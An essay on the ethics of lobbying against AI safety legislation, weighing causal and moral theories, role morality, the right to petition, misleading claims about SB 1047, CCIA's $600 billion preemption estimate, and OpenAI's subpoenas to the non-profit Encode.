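| View | Defeating a bill | Weakening a law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Honoré | Can be responsible if they induced or misled legislators | The same |
| Ned Hall | The harm depends on their work, but they do not produce it | The same |
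| Skow | Not a cause of the harm | A cause, if the law was already holding the danger back |
| Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
| McMahan | Unclear, because they persuade legislators not to provide protection | Closer to doing harm, unless they act on the legislators' behalf |
| Hanser | Preventing people from being saved, which is worse if the means of protection belonged to others | The same |
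| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm, which they should accept some cost to avoid | The same |

SB 1047 never took effect, so its opponents blocked a safeguard. The ten-year moratorium would have gone further, because it also covered state laws already in force. The EU's digital omnibus falls in between, because it delayed rules that had been adopted but did not yet apply. On Skow's test the delay was mostly blocking, but people had more reason to expect those rules to take effect than they would with an ordinary bill.

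If SB 53 was making a developer hold back an unsafe model, federal preemption would interrupt a working safeguard, and on Skow's view the people who secured preemption would help cause any harm that followed. If the law had not yet restrained anyone, they would only be blocking it.

People may also judge opposition to new safety laws differently as such laws become common. Hart and Honoré observed that people look for something abnormal when they ask what caused a harm. We don't usually blame oxygen for a house fire, but we might blame it for a fire in a laboratory that was supposed to keep oxygen out. In early 2024 no American state had a frontier safety law, so the lack of one looked normal. Three states now have one. If a catastrophe happens in a state that rejected one, people will be more likely to ask who persuaded the state to reject it.

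## Does doing a lawful job, or using the right to petition, excuse the lobbyist?

A lobbyist whose work contributed to harm may still say that she was only doing her job, or that the US Constitution gives her the right to do it. A request that mainly benefits one company is a good test of both defences.

Suppose the state in Ruth's story takes up the testing bill again, and this time it is sure to pass. Ruth's boss asks her to get the company's own models exempted. She drafts an amendment that exempts any model "derived from a model released before 2024". The wording sounds neutral, but only her company's models fit it. Those models are as capable as its rivals', and nobody outside the company has tested them. The exemption would save the company $4 million and two months on each release. Ruth takes it to a committee aide in a private meeting.

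### The lawyer's excuse

Role morality is the view that a professional role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. Lawyers are the usual example. A defence lawyer may question an honest witness in a way that makes her look unreliable, which would be cruel outside court. The standard justification is that each side's lawyer makes the strongest case, and an impartial judge or jury then works out the truth. If lawyers held back whenever they doubted their clients, they would be deciding the cases themselves. In *The adversary system excuse* (2009), the legal philosopher David Luban quotes a lawyer who said it was not his responsibility to believe or disbelieve the client, because "the lawyer is a technician".

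Some lobbyists see their own work the same way. Thomas Susman, a Washington lawyer who once chaired the American Bar Association's committee on lobbying, asked whether it was his job to choose between cheap hydroelectric power for the poor and unspoiled rivers. "I think that's Congress's role, not mine," he said (quoted in Ostas 2007, *The Law and Ethics of K Street*). On this view, Ruth may ask for the exemption and leave the legislators to decide whether it would endanger the public.

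In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban accepted that a role can excuse some acts, but only if the role itself is well justified. A lawyer has to show that the role requires the act, that the legal system needs the role, and that the system does enough good to be worth having. Luban thought the last step was weak for most lawsuits. West German judges did much of the questioning that American lawyers do, so a system could be fair without relying on two competing advocates. The best argument for the American system was the practical one that it was not clearly worse than the alternatives and would be disruptive to replace. That argument might excuse minor wrongs, but not serious ones.

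Luban made an exception for criminal defence, where one person faces a state that can imprison them. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (2013) describes, by contrast, law professors in Havana who thought a lawyer's first job was to find out whether the client was guilty. Ruth's company faces a testing requirement, not prison, and it probably employs more people who understand the tests than the legislature does.

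In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum discussed Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for the king and then for the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could say that executions were his profession and that other people decided who deserved to die. Applbaum concluded that roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that would be wrong without them.

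Applbaum also examined the arguments that people in such jobs use. One is that everybody has agreed to the rules. A boxer agrees to be hit, but hospital patients never agreed to let Ruth and a committee aide make decisions about their safety. Another is that the role changes what the act is, so that a lawyer who misleads a jury is "advocating", not deceiving. Ruth could similarly say that she is preserving flexibility. But a new description doesn't make the old one false, and her amendment would still leave powerful models untested.

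### Is a legislature like a courtroom?

Even if the excuse works for lawyers, lobbyists can use it only if legislatures have similar safeguards. The table develops a comparison by Ostas.

| Safeguard | In court | In a legislature |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | Usually a lawyer for each side | Only people who know about the proposal and can afford to respond |
| An impartial judge | Judges must step aside if they have a stake in the case | Legislators may need donations or hope for a job in the industry |
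| Rules of evidence | Witnesses testify under oath and the other side can question them | Few rules for letters and none for private conversations |
| Disclosure | Each side must show the other much of its evidence before the trial | Registers list clients and spending, but not what the lobbyist told officials |
| No private contact with the judge | Strict rule | Private meetings are normal |
| A record and an appeal | Both | No record of most meetings, and no appeal, though legislators can change the law later |

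Defenders of lobbying reply that legislatures hear from many people, which may be better than hearing from only two. The debate over SB 1047 supports this reply. Campaign groups, AI company employees and investors all argued in public, and anyone could read the companies' letters. Ostas agrees that a lobbyist may argue for only one side in an open debate like this, citing gas exploration in Alaska and stem cell research as examples.

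Ostas's contrasting example is a trade association of morticians that is the only group lobbying on the profession's licensing rules. The press isn't interested, and the legislators' staff know little about the subject. The association could get the state to set needlessly high standards, which would keep out competitors and raise prices. Ostas thinks it would be wrong to try, because nobody is arguing for the public.

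A lobbyist's role can therefore excuse her work on one part of a bill but not on another. When Ruth's company openly opposed the whole bill, the bill's supporters could answer her. Her exemption is more like the morticians' standards, because it is one clause in a long bill and campaigners might not notice it until the bill is law.

The aide has duties too. The law professor Heidi Li Feldman argues in *Toward an Ethics of Being Lobbied* (2014) that officials must communicate with people who cannot or ordinarily do not contact them. An aide who did this would call a hospital and an independent testing expert before accepting the amendment. But Ruth can hardly rely on the aide to do this if she asked for a private meeting to avoid those people.

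Another reply is that officials need the industry's knowledge. John F. Kennedy wrote in 1956 that many lobbyists were "expert technicians" who could explain difficult subjects clearly. This is true of AI, but it is a poor argument for one-sided advocacy. If the aide depends on Ruth to explain what the tests involve, she is acting more like an expert witness than an advocate. In English courts, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the person paying them.

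Lobbyists also do much that isn't zealous advocacy. An LSE blog article points out that lawmaking requires compromise, so lobbyists often have to give up part of what their members want. They may also represent thousands of people who disagree with one another, which lawyers seldom do. A trade association's lobbyist uses judgement in deciding whose interests to press, so can't plausibly claim to be merely carrying out instructions.

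A simpler problem with the role defence is that, as Ostas notes, clients cannot authorise somebody else to do what they may not do themselves. If it would have been wrong for the chief executive to seek the exemption in person, hiring Ruth does not give the company permission to seek it. The defence therefore depends on whether anyone may make this request, and a company will often answer that it has a constitutional right to do so.

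### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". In the early United States, citizens sent Congress written petitions, which it had to consider. According to Ostas, this practice became impractical and had died out by the middle of the nineteenth century. Courts now treat petitioning mainly as an extension of free speech. They would strike down almost any law that limited what lobbyists could say to officials about policy, but have usually upheld laws that make lobbyists disclose their work.

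The right to petition also protects companies from some lawsuits by their competitors. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, a company is generally not liable under antitrust law for asking the government to do something that would reduce competition. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc* describes the earlier case. Twenty-four railroads ran a publicity campaign against truckers and made some of it look like the spontaneous work of other people. As a result, the governor of Pennsylvania vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the campaign did not violate antitrust law.

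The protection does not cover a sham, in which a company pretends to seek government action but is really using the process to interfere with a competitor's business. The First Amendment Encyclopedia also describes a 1972 case about trucking companies, in which the Court held that the right does not necessarily protect companies that act together to keep others from using courts and agencies. Neither limit would apply to Ruth, because she really wants the exemption. Rivals could not successfully sue her company under antitrust law just for asking for it, even if the exemption put them at a disadvantage.

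The Court did not endorse the railroads' behaviour. LexPlug's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc*, a summary of the case, calls their disguised publicity "reprehensible" but explains that the main antitrust statute "is not a code of ethics for the political arena".

According to a Pomona College outline of *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's central point is that people can have a right that others not interfere with what they do, even when it is wrong. One of his examples is a man who campaigns and votes for an organisation he knows has racist leanings. The state should not stop him, but his neighbours may say that he is behaving badly. Waldron argued that rights must cover some wrong acts, because if people had a right to do only what was morally correct, they would be free to choose only in trivial matters.

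Ruth may therefore have a right to ask for the exemption and still be wrong to ask. The right is a good defense against a criminal charge, but it doesn't show that a colleague is wrong to think she shouldn't have asked.

The reasons for the right are also weaker in Ruth's case than in the voter's. Ori Herstein, in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, bases it mainly on personal autonomy, because people need some freedom to act wrongly in order to shape their own lives. A company has no life of its own to shape, and Ruth is presenting her employer's position, which may not be hers. Better reasons to protect corporate petitions are that officials need the information and that a government that could choose which petitions to allow might silence its critics. These are strong reasons not to punish Ruth, but they don't show that asking for the exemption is decent.

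### Heath: profit only within fair rules

The philosopher Joseph Heath derives limits on lobbying from the reasons for having markets. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), he compares business to sport. Runners train harder to beat one another, which gives spectators faster races. Steroids also help runners win, but they damage the runners' health, and once one runner takes them, the others feel pressure to do the same. Good rules therefore permit training and ban steroids, although both are ways of competing.

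Companies similarly compete by cutting prices, which hurts their rivals but benefits customers. That benefit justifies letting them be so ruthless with one another. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river also undercuts its rivals, but only by harming people downstream. This is a market failure, in which pursuing profit no longer serves the public well. Heath argues that companies should not exploit such failures, even where the law allows it.

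Heath calls it "doubly unethical" for a company to lobby against rules meant to correct a market failure, because the company first profits from the failure and then spends money to preserve it. His examples include the oil companies that fought the ban on leaded petrol and the carmakers that fought compulsory seat belts.

The argument applies directly to frontier models. The patients in Ruth's story neither bought nor sold the model that harmed them, so its price did not reflect the risk to them. A testing law tries to correct this by making developers spend money on reducing the risk. By Heath's standard, Ruth's company may build a better model than its rivals or run the tests more cheaply, but it may not save $4 million by getting out of the tests.

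Heath accepts that competition puts real pressure on managers, and that this may excuse some conduct without making it right. Ruth's boss might say that two months is a long delay when rivals are about to release new models. But the bill would impose the same tests on those rivals, which removes most of that excuse. An exemption for one company would bring the pressure back, because every other developer would have a reason to ask for its own.

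Heath's rule is too broad because it covers any law meant to correct a market failure, even a badly written one. Taken literally, it would forbid companies to oppose a testing law that did no good. A more sensible version would let a company oppose a flawed law if it supported an alternative that would address the problem at least as well. Under that version, Anthropic could ask for its changes to SB 1047 if it had good reason to think that liability for catastrophes would make developers careful. The companies that backed the ten-year moratorium could not use this defence, because the moratorium offered no substitute.

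Other critics object to the theory behind the rule. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that even a perfectly efficient market can allow serious harm, and that in real markets Heath's approach demands either too much of companies or too little. A reviewer of Heath's later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, asks why a company would give up lawful profit to make the market more efficient. Heath concedes that competition would probably keep any company from following all his rules in the near term. This is a good argument for making the rules compulsory, and so for laws like the one Ruth's company wants to escape.

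*Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when companies seek special favours from the state and the public suffers, the failure is the government's, not the market's. This argument fits the exemption quite well, since only the legislature could grant it. But it doesn't excuse Ruth, who would be trying to cause that failure.

### Defending corporate lobbying, or rejecting it

Heath's approach allows ordinary corporate lobbying. A post on the Business Ethics Blog applied it to the Canadian telephone companies Bell, Rogers and Telus, and accepted lobbying as a proper part of their managers' job, with the limit that managers who benefit from a market should be committed to competition. Ruth's amendment fails by this standard too, because her company's rivals would still have to pay for tests.

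Some libertarians justify lobbying as self-defence. They argue that because laws are backed by force, a company may lobby against an unjust one, much as an innocent person may hire a lawyer to fight a criminal charge. This argument does not cover lobbying for a subsidy or a tariff, because the company is then trying to use the state's force to take something from other people, which on this view is morally like attacking them.

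A company can reasonably argue self-defence when its opponents have written a law to ruin it. The argument is weak in Ruth's case, because the tests protect other people from a danger that her company's models may create. Requiring them is no more an attack on the company than requiring a brake check is an attack on a driver.

Ostas also starts from the fact that law is backed by force, but reaches the stricter conclusion that private gain is not a good enough reason to try to shape what the state will force others to do. Feldman objects to lobbying more broadly, arguing that it contributes to injustice by making it harder for officials to serve everyone fairly. That may be true of the system as a whole, but it is a weak reason to blame every lobbyist. Hospitals and safety groups lobby too, and officials would know less about AI risks if they stopped. Feldman's proposal that officials seek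 out people they don't normally hear from is a better response.

### Codes of conduct and the OECD

Lobbyists' own codes are mostly less strict than the philosophers' standards. According to AALEP, an association of lobbyists in Brussels, the subjects these codes usually cover include honesty, conflicts of interest, confidentiality, public education and duties to governmental institutions. The American League of Lobbyists' code, as it stood in 2007, told members to advance their clients' interests "vigorously and diligently". Ostas found no mention of the common good in it.

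The Woodstock Principles, which a research centre at Georgetown University published in 2002 after interviewing lobbyists, are more demanding. City Ethics' *Winter Reading* explains that the centre distinguished between having a political right and exercising it responsibly. Under the principles, lobbyists should consider the common good as well as the client's interests. They should also be candid with officials about what a proposal would do, so Ruth would have to tell the aide that only her company would benefit.

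The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) is the most recent of these standards. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and its recommendations are not legally binding. This one is addressed mainly to governments, though it encourages companies to follow it too. It treats lobbying as legitimate but recommends that governments:

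- publish who lobbied whom, about which rule, with what aim, and any documents they handed over
- apply similar openness to lobbying through trade associations, think tanks and campaigns that present themselves as grassroots movements
- require officials to seek out the views of under-represented groups
- ensure that companies' lobbying is consistent with their commitments on responsible business conduct

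Consistency is an especially useful standard for AI because many large developers have publicly promised to test their models. An exemption that saves Ruth's company two months on each release makes sense only if the company plans to test less than the law would require. That plan would contradict any claim that the company will run the tests anyway and objects only to the legal duty.

The table applies these standards to Ruth's request.

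| Standard | May Ruth ask for the exemption? |
|---|---|
| The league's 2007 code | Yes, and she should press for it vigorously |
| Woodstock Principles | Only if she has considered the public's safety and tells the aide who would benefit |
| Ostas | Not in a private meeting where nobody speaks for the public |
| Heath | No, because the tests are meant to correct a market failure |
| Self-defence | Only if the tests are unjust |
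| OECD | Yes, but the government should publish the request, and it should match the company's public commitments |

Ostas's standard is the easiest for policy staff to follow, because they don't have to know whether the tests would work. Ruth could send the amendment to the whole committee, say plainly that it covers only her company's models, and let the bill's supporters respond. If her boss insists on a private meeting because the amendment would fail in a public one, she probably should not ask for the amendment.

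A different exemption could meet all of these standards. Suppose the company's models had already passed equally strict federal tests, and Ruth openly proposed that no developer that had passed them should have to repeat them. The public would lose no protection, and rivals could use the same rule. Chris Lehane's 2025 request to California was also open to any developer, but he asked the state to accept a signed agreement instead of a passed test.

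## Does sincere belief that a law is bad excuse opposing it, and which methods are wrong anyway?

Suppose instead that Ruth reads all of the original testing bill carefully and notices that developers would have to run sixty days of tests every time they change a model. Her company sometimes has to repair a model within hours because somebody has found a way to make it write malicious software. She asks the security engineers how much damage a sixty-day delay would do, talks to the senator's adviser, and concludes that the bill would hurt more people than it protected. In her letter, she names her employer, includes the engineers' figures, and offers to support the bill if the senator exempts emergency repairs. The senator refuses and the bill fails. Then the hospital attack happens, through a model that the tests would have stopped.

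Ruth was wrong, but it is hard to blame her for the deaths. She did what anyone should do about a bill they have good reason to think dangerous. If only people who turn out to be right may oppose a bill, nobody can safely oppose one, and legislators will pass more bad laws. The bill's supporters were taking a risk too. If it had passed and the delay had left thousands of hospitals exposed, they would want to be excused for the same reason.

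Ruth may still owe something afterwards. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think it odd if the driver felt no worse than a bystander. Ruth could reasonably feel worse than a bystander too, and now that she knows what the tests would have done, she has a strong reason to help pass the next bill.

This defence depends on how much work she did to understand the bill. In the original story, she spent two days on a letter and may not have read the bill.

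### When ignorance excuses

Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) starts with a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He meant well, but he didn't know the danger because he hadn't read a recent medical journal that explained it. Smith called his failure to read it the "benighting act" and the treatment the "unwitting wrongful act". He is clearly to blame for not reading the journal, but less clearly to blame for the injury, because he was trying to help when he treated the baby. If he isn't to blame for the injury, then a lobbyist who carelessly misreads a bill is to blame only for the carelessness, and is equally to blame whether or not people die as a result.

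Gideon Rosen drew a more sceptical conclusion in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and later work. He argued that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires an earlier failure, such as the doctor not reading the journal. But the doctor may have honestly thought the journal could wait, so we have to look for a still earlier failure, and so on, until we find a moment when he knew he was doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thought we can seldom be confident of finding one. He applied this to moral beliefs as well, so an ancient slave owner who had never had reason to question slavery might not be to blame for owning slaves.

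Rosen's argument seems to excuse any lobbyist who has never doubted that regulation is harmful, but in this job it is fairly easy to find a moment when someone knowingly does wrong. Policy staff are paid to read bills. A manager who tells a legislator what a clause requires without having read it knows, as she speaks, that she is vouching for something she hasn't checked.

Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), accepted that ignorance of the facts can excuse people but denied that false moral beliefs do. In one of her examples, Max works for a Mafia family and believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. His sincerity does not excuse him, because he cares too little about the people he kills. If Ruth thinks the tests won't work, she may be making a factual mistake. If she knows they would save lives but believes her duty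 to her employer matters more, she is making a moral mistake like Max's, though a milder one.

Harman's view is less convincing about hard moral questions. People who care a great deal about strangers can disagree about whether a small chance of catastrophe justifies delaying useful medical research. I would blame someone for a wrong answer only if it came from not caring enough or not bothering to think.

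### Working for the company that benefits

In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same file. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading it, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how people read the evidence, though nobody had asked them to be unfair.

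A policy manager nearly always knows which side she will argue before she reads the bill. Her belief that the bill is bad can therefore be sincere and still deserve less trust than an outsider's, and she should recognise this. She can ask a colleague who supports the bill to look for mistakes in her argument, or write down in advance what evidence would change her mind. Knowing her side in advance doesn't show that she is wrong. Campaigners for safety laws are also paid to take a side, and she may have joined the company because she already held its views.

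She also works in the same building as people who study the danger. AI companies publish reports, often called system cards, on how they tested their models and what went wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, praising the company's work on system cards while condemning "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Policy staff can hardly say they could not have learned about the risks, because they could ask their colleagues. They also knew in 2024 that some well-informed colleagues disagreed with them about SB 1047. OpenAI's Jason Kwon has pointed out that the company told employees they were free to express their own views on that bill.

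A researcher can show that a model could help somebody make a weapon without showing that a particular bill would prevent it. Policy staff may understand the bill better than the researcher, and they can reasonably say that it won't fix the problem. It would be much harder to excuse telling a legislator that the problem is science fiction while the company's own researchers are publishing evidence of it.

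### The claim that developers could go to jail

According to the California Legislature's summary, earlier versions of SB 1047 required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could be jailed merely for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software.

The claim that California's AI safety bill would have made it a crime for founders to fail to foresee a misuse was false. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) explains that a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false, so a founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime. In a public letter, Senator Wiener objected to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator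 and Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2024).

Andreessen Horowitz had made a narrower claim. The introduction to its podcast interview *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency could lead to jail for perjury. The bill implied something close to this, but only if the developer knew the statement was false.

In its August reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury requiring purposeful conduct. But the firm pointed out that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements, such as how large a harm their model might reasonably cause. It feared that they could face prosecution for leaving out some unlikely disaster, and that their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less useful. Lengerich, a critic who had talked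 to Wiener's office early on, similarly told Bloomberg Law that perjury makes more sense for statements about the past than for predictions about a general-purpose technology.

These are good objections to the drafting. A prediction can still be a lie if the person signing it doesn't believe it. Proving what somebody believed about a future risk is difficult, but an ambitious prosecutor might try. Y Combinator's sentence is still false. There is no public evidence that its staff knew that, so the charge against them is culpable ignorance, because Y Combinator could afford to ask a lawyer what perjury means before warning start-up founders about prison. Anyone who repeated the claim after Wiener's letter had even less excuse.

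Legislators removed the perjury clause in August and left ordinary civil liability for lying to the government. Brookings doubts that this changed much, since prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. The founders were more clearly harmed, since some of them may have opposed the bill for fear of a punishment it did not contain.

Other misstatements were easier to make honestly. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI because developers cannot switch off copies they have given away. By then legislators had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, but another phrase in the bill still seemed to cover every large model until the final amendments corrected it. Li therefore had some reason for her reading, though it was probably wrong.

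Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings treats this as a misreading, but the $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuning was only added to the bill two weeks after the firm's letter. The firm did overstate the bill's reach when it said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

### The $600 billion estimate

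The trade association CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. In November 2025, while Congress was considering whether to put preemption in the defence bill, CCIA published *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener. He divided the $600 billion into $39 billion from cheaper government contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue.

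For the contracts, Wagener started from the $1.3 trillion the federal government might spend on professional services over ten years. He took 15% as the productivity gain for workers who use AI, and assumed preemption would raise its use by 20%. Multiplying these gives a 3% improvement, worth $39 billion. The 20% is a guess, but he openly presents it as an assumption.

The tax calculation has a much bigger problem. It relies on a forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper forecasts that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035, which would be worth about $660 billion a year by then. Wagener assumed the government would collect 17.3% of the gain each year and added up ten years of revenue.

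But Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it and did not estimate the effect of preemption. Wagener attributed the entire gain to overriding state laws, which makes sense only if those laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. His own article makes the weaker claim that without preemption "most of" the benefits would arrive later.

A rough correction uses Wagener's other assumption. If preemption raised the use of AI by 20% throughout the economy, and tax revenue from AI rose in proportion, one sixth of that revenue (20/120) would be due to preemption. Assuming the 20% is right, that is about $94 billion instead of $561 billion, which would reduce the total saving to about $133 billion.

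Arnon's page also gives a "very preliminary" estimate that generative AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA's estimate of the saving from preemption alone is one and a half times as large, and Wagener doesn't mention the lower figure.

He had published a smaller estimate six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), when Congress was debating the ten-year moratorium. The table shows how the figure more than doubled.

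| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in AI use from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total over ten years | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The increase came from the tax calculation, even though AI's forecast effect on the economy was smaller in November. In May Wagener used a forecast that AI would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, but he counted this as a flat $120 billion a year and attributed all of it to preemption. In November he let the gain build up from year to year.

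Wagener's defence is that states would keep passing conflicting laws until the use of AI slowed "to a crawl". He also called his result conservative because he had chosen the lowest of four forecasts. But all four were forecasts of what AI might do for the economy, so choosing the lowest doesn't fix the mistake. He did publish his method, which counts in his favour because it lets anyone find the problem. A legislator who hears only the total won't find it, and Broadband Breakfast was still reporting the figure in November 2026, with a warning that it depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

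### What businesses cite when they write to regulators

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined the evidence cited in public comments across the whole debate. They started with 13,698 comments on federal proposals and requests that had led to some government response, then removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used a language model to find the sentences that cited a source in the remaining 2,664 comments, and tested its accuracy on documents they had marked by hand. They then sorted the sources by type and compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

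In documents of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Only individuals cited fewer than businesses. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mainly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blogs.

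Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and their associations supply the legal argument.

About half of business comments cited the business's own work, which was not reliably different from the share in other groups. The researchers had expected businesses to do this more than others, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. Just 38 organisations, including universities and campaign groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. In a smaller comparison limited to research articles, 64% of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

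The researchers describe businesses as "issue advocates", who argue for one policy, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who present a range of options. Their data don't fully support the second label, because they didn't record which policies the comments supported or whether the sources backed up the claims. A campaign group can easily cite forty papers that all support the same policy, and Wagener's article has plenty of citations too. A business may also cite few sources because it is reporting what its own engineers have seen. But the researchers fairly point out that AI companies often call for evidence-based policy, so regulators have good reason to ask them for more evidence.

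### Hidden funders

People use the source of an argument to decide how carefully to check it. A legislator who knows who funds CCIA can check the $600 billion figure more carefully. She can't do this if the funders are secret, as they can be with Build American AI, the non-profit in the Leading the Future network.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had lost their jobs and faced violence when their membership became known. An AI company employee who secretly gives money to a group her employer dislikes could make a weaker version of that argument, but a billionaire investor whose views on regulation are already famous could not.

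Kwon has also complained of secrecy on the other side. He wrote that the funding of Encode, a small non-profit that worked on SB 53, "has not been fully disclosed", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. The public would have had good reason to want to know if a rival had secretly been paying for Encode's campaign. But Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and now criticises its restructuring, replied that Encode had included funding information in the court brief that OpenAI was complaining about. The way OpenAI tried to find out raised a much more serious objection.

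### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin, who had earlier worked on SB 1047, was general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees. He waited to tell the full story until October, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, because he had not wanted a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). By then at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

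OpenAI sent them as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the company's restructuring. Encode was not a party to the case, but had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Calvin says that Musk has never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that a request limited to Musk might have been in good faith. But OpenAI's nine requests included one for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI" and another for the name of every funder, with the amount and date of each gift. Encode objected and handed over nothing.

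Kwon defended the subpoenas in public. He argued that:

- Encode had chosen to support Musk in a lawsuit, and subpoenas are a routine way to find out about such connections
- lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request
- deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and this one had telephoned ahead
- OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

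The point about the deputy is reasonable, and the visit probably looked more sinister than it was. The other points are weaker. Page argues that companies very rarely subpoena a non-profit for filing a brief of this kind, and that at least three of the other groups hadn't filed one. All of them had, however, publicly criticized OpenAI's restructuring. He also says one group received a request about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. Kwon is right that lawyers can negotiate a broad request down, but a group with three employees has to pay a lawyer to do it. OpenAI didn't ask Newsom to veto SB 53, but Lehane's letter had asked for a way to comply with it by signing an agreement with somebody else.

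In late August, a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from asking further questions about Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible involvement (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI's subpoena to Encode covered both subjects, but the ruling does not settle whether the requests about SB 53 were improper.

None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that aggressive outside lawyers may have written the requests without much supervision. thezvi puts much of the blame on Chris Lehane, but bases this on Lehane's reputation, not on evidence that he ordered the subpoenas. Still, OpenAI could easily have foreseen how a tiny organisation would be affected by a demand for its private messages about a bill that was still being debated. Once the complaints were public, Kwon stood by the request when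 he could have called it a mistake.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, made one of the clearest objections. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and thought OpenAI should take part in debates over bills like SB 53, but he warned against actions that make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He gave no opinion on SB 53 because his objection didn't depend on whether the bill was good.

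OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team early in 2026 and made him chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He left in July, reportedly telling colleagues that no single incident was the reason (AInauten, *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company*, 2026). There is no public evidence that either change was a punishment.

### If the law really was bad

If SB 1047 would have done more harm than good, the people who helped defeat it have no resulting catastrophe to answer for. Heath's objection that companies shouldn't lobby to preserve a market failure also doesn't apply if the bill would have made that failure worse. A manager who opposed the bill without reading it would not be to blame for any harm, but she would still have been careless and right only by luck, and the same carelessness could make her next letter inaccurate.

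The false claim about prison would still be wrong. It misled founders about their own legal position, and legislators were entitled to accurate objections. In an extreme case, I can imagine defending a lie that stopped a disastrous law. But a lobbyist with good arguments rarely needs to lie. If her honest arguments keep failing to persuade people who understand the subject, she should consider whether she is wrong about the law.

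Whether it is wrong to present evidence selectively depends more on the setting. In an open debate, a lobbyist may leave her opponents to make their own best points. But it is wrong for her to use a number that her source doesn't support, even if her conclusion is correct. If preemption would help the economy, CCIA can estimate how much of the gain preemption would cause.

Hiding a funder does less damage when the argument is easy to check, and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who paid for it. But hiding the funder still takes away one of the legislator's reasons to check. Intimidation directly harms people who are taking part in the debate, whatever the merits of the bill. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and it would have been just as stressful if SB 53 had been a bad bill.

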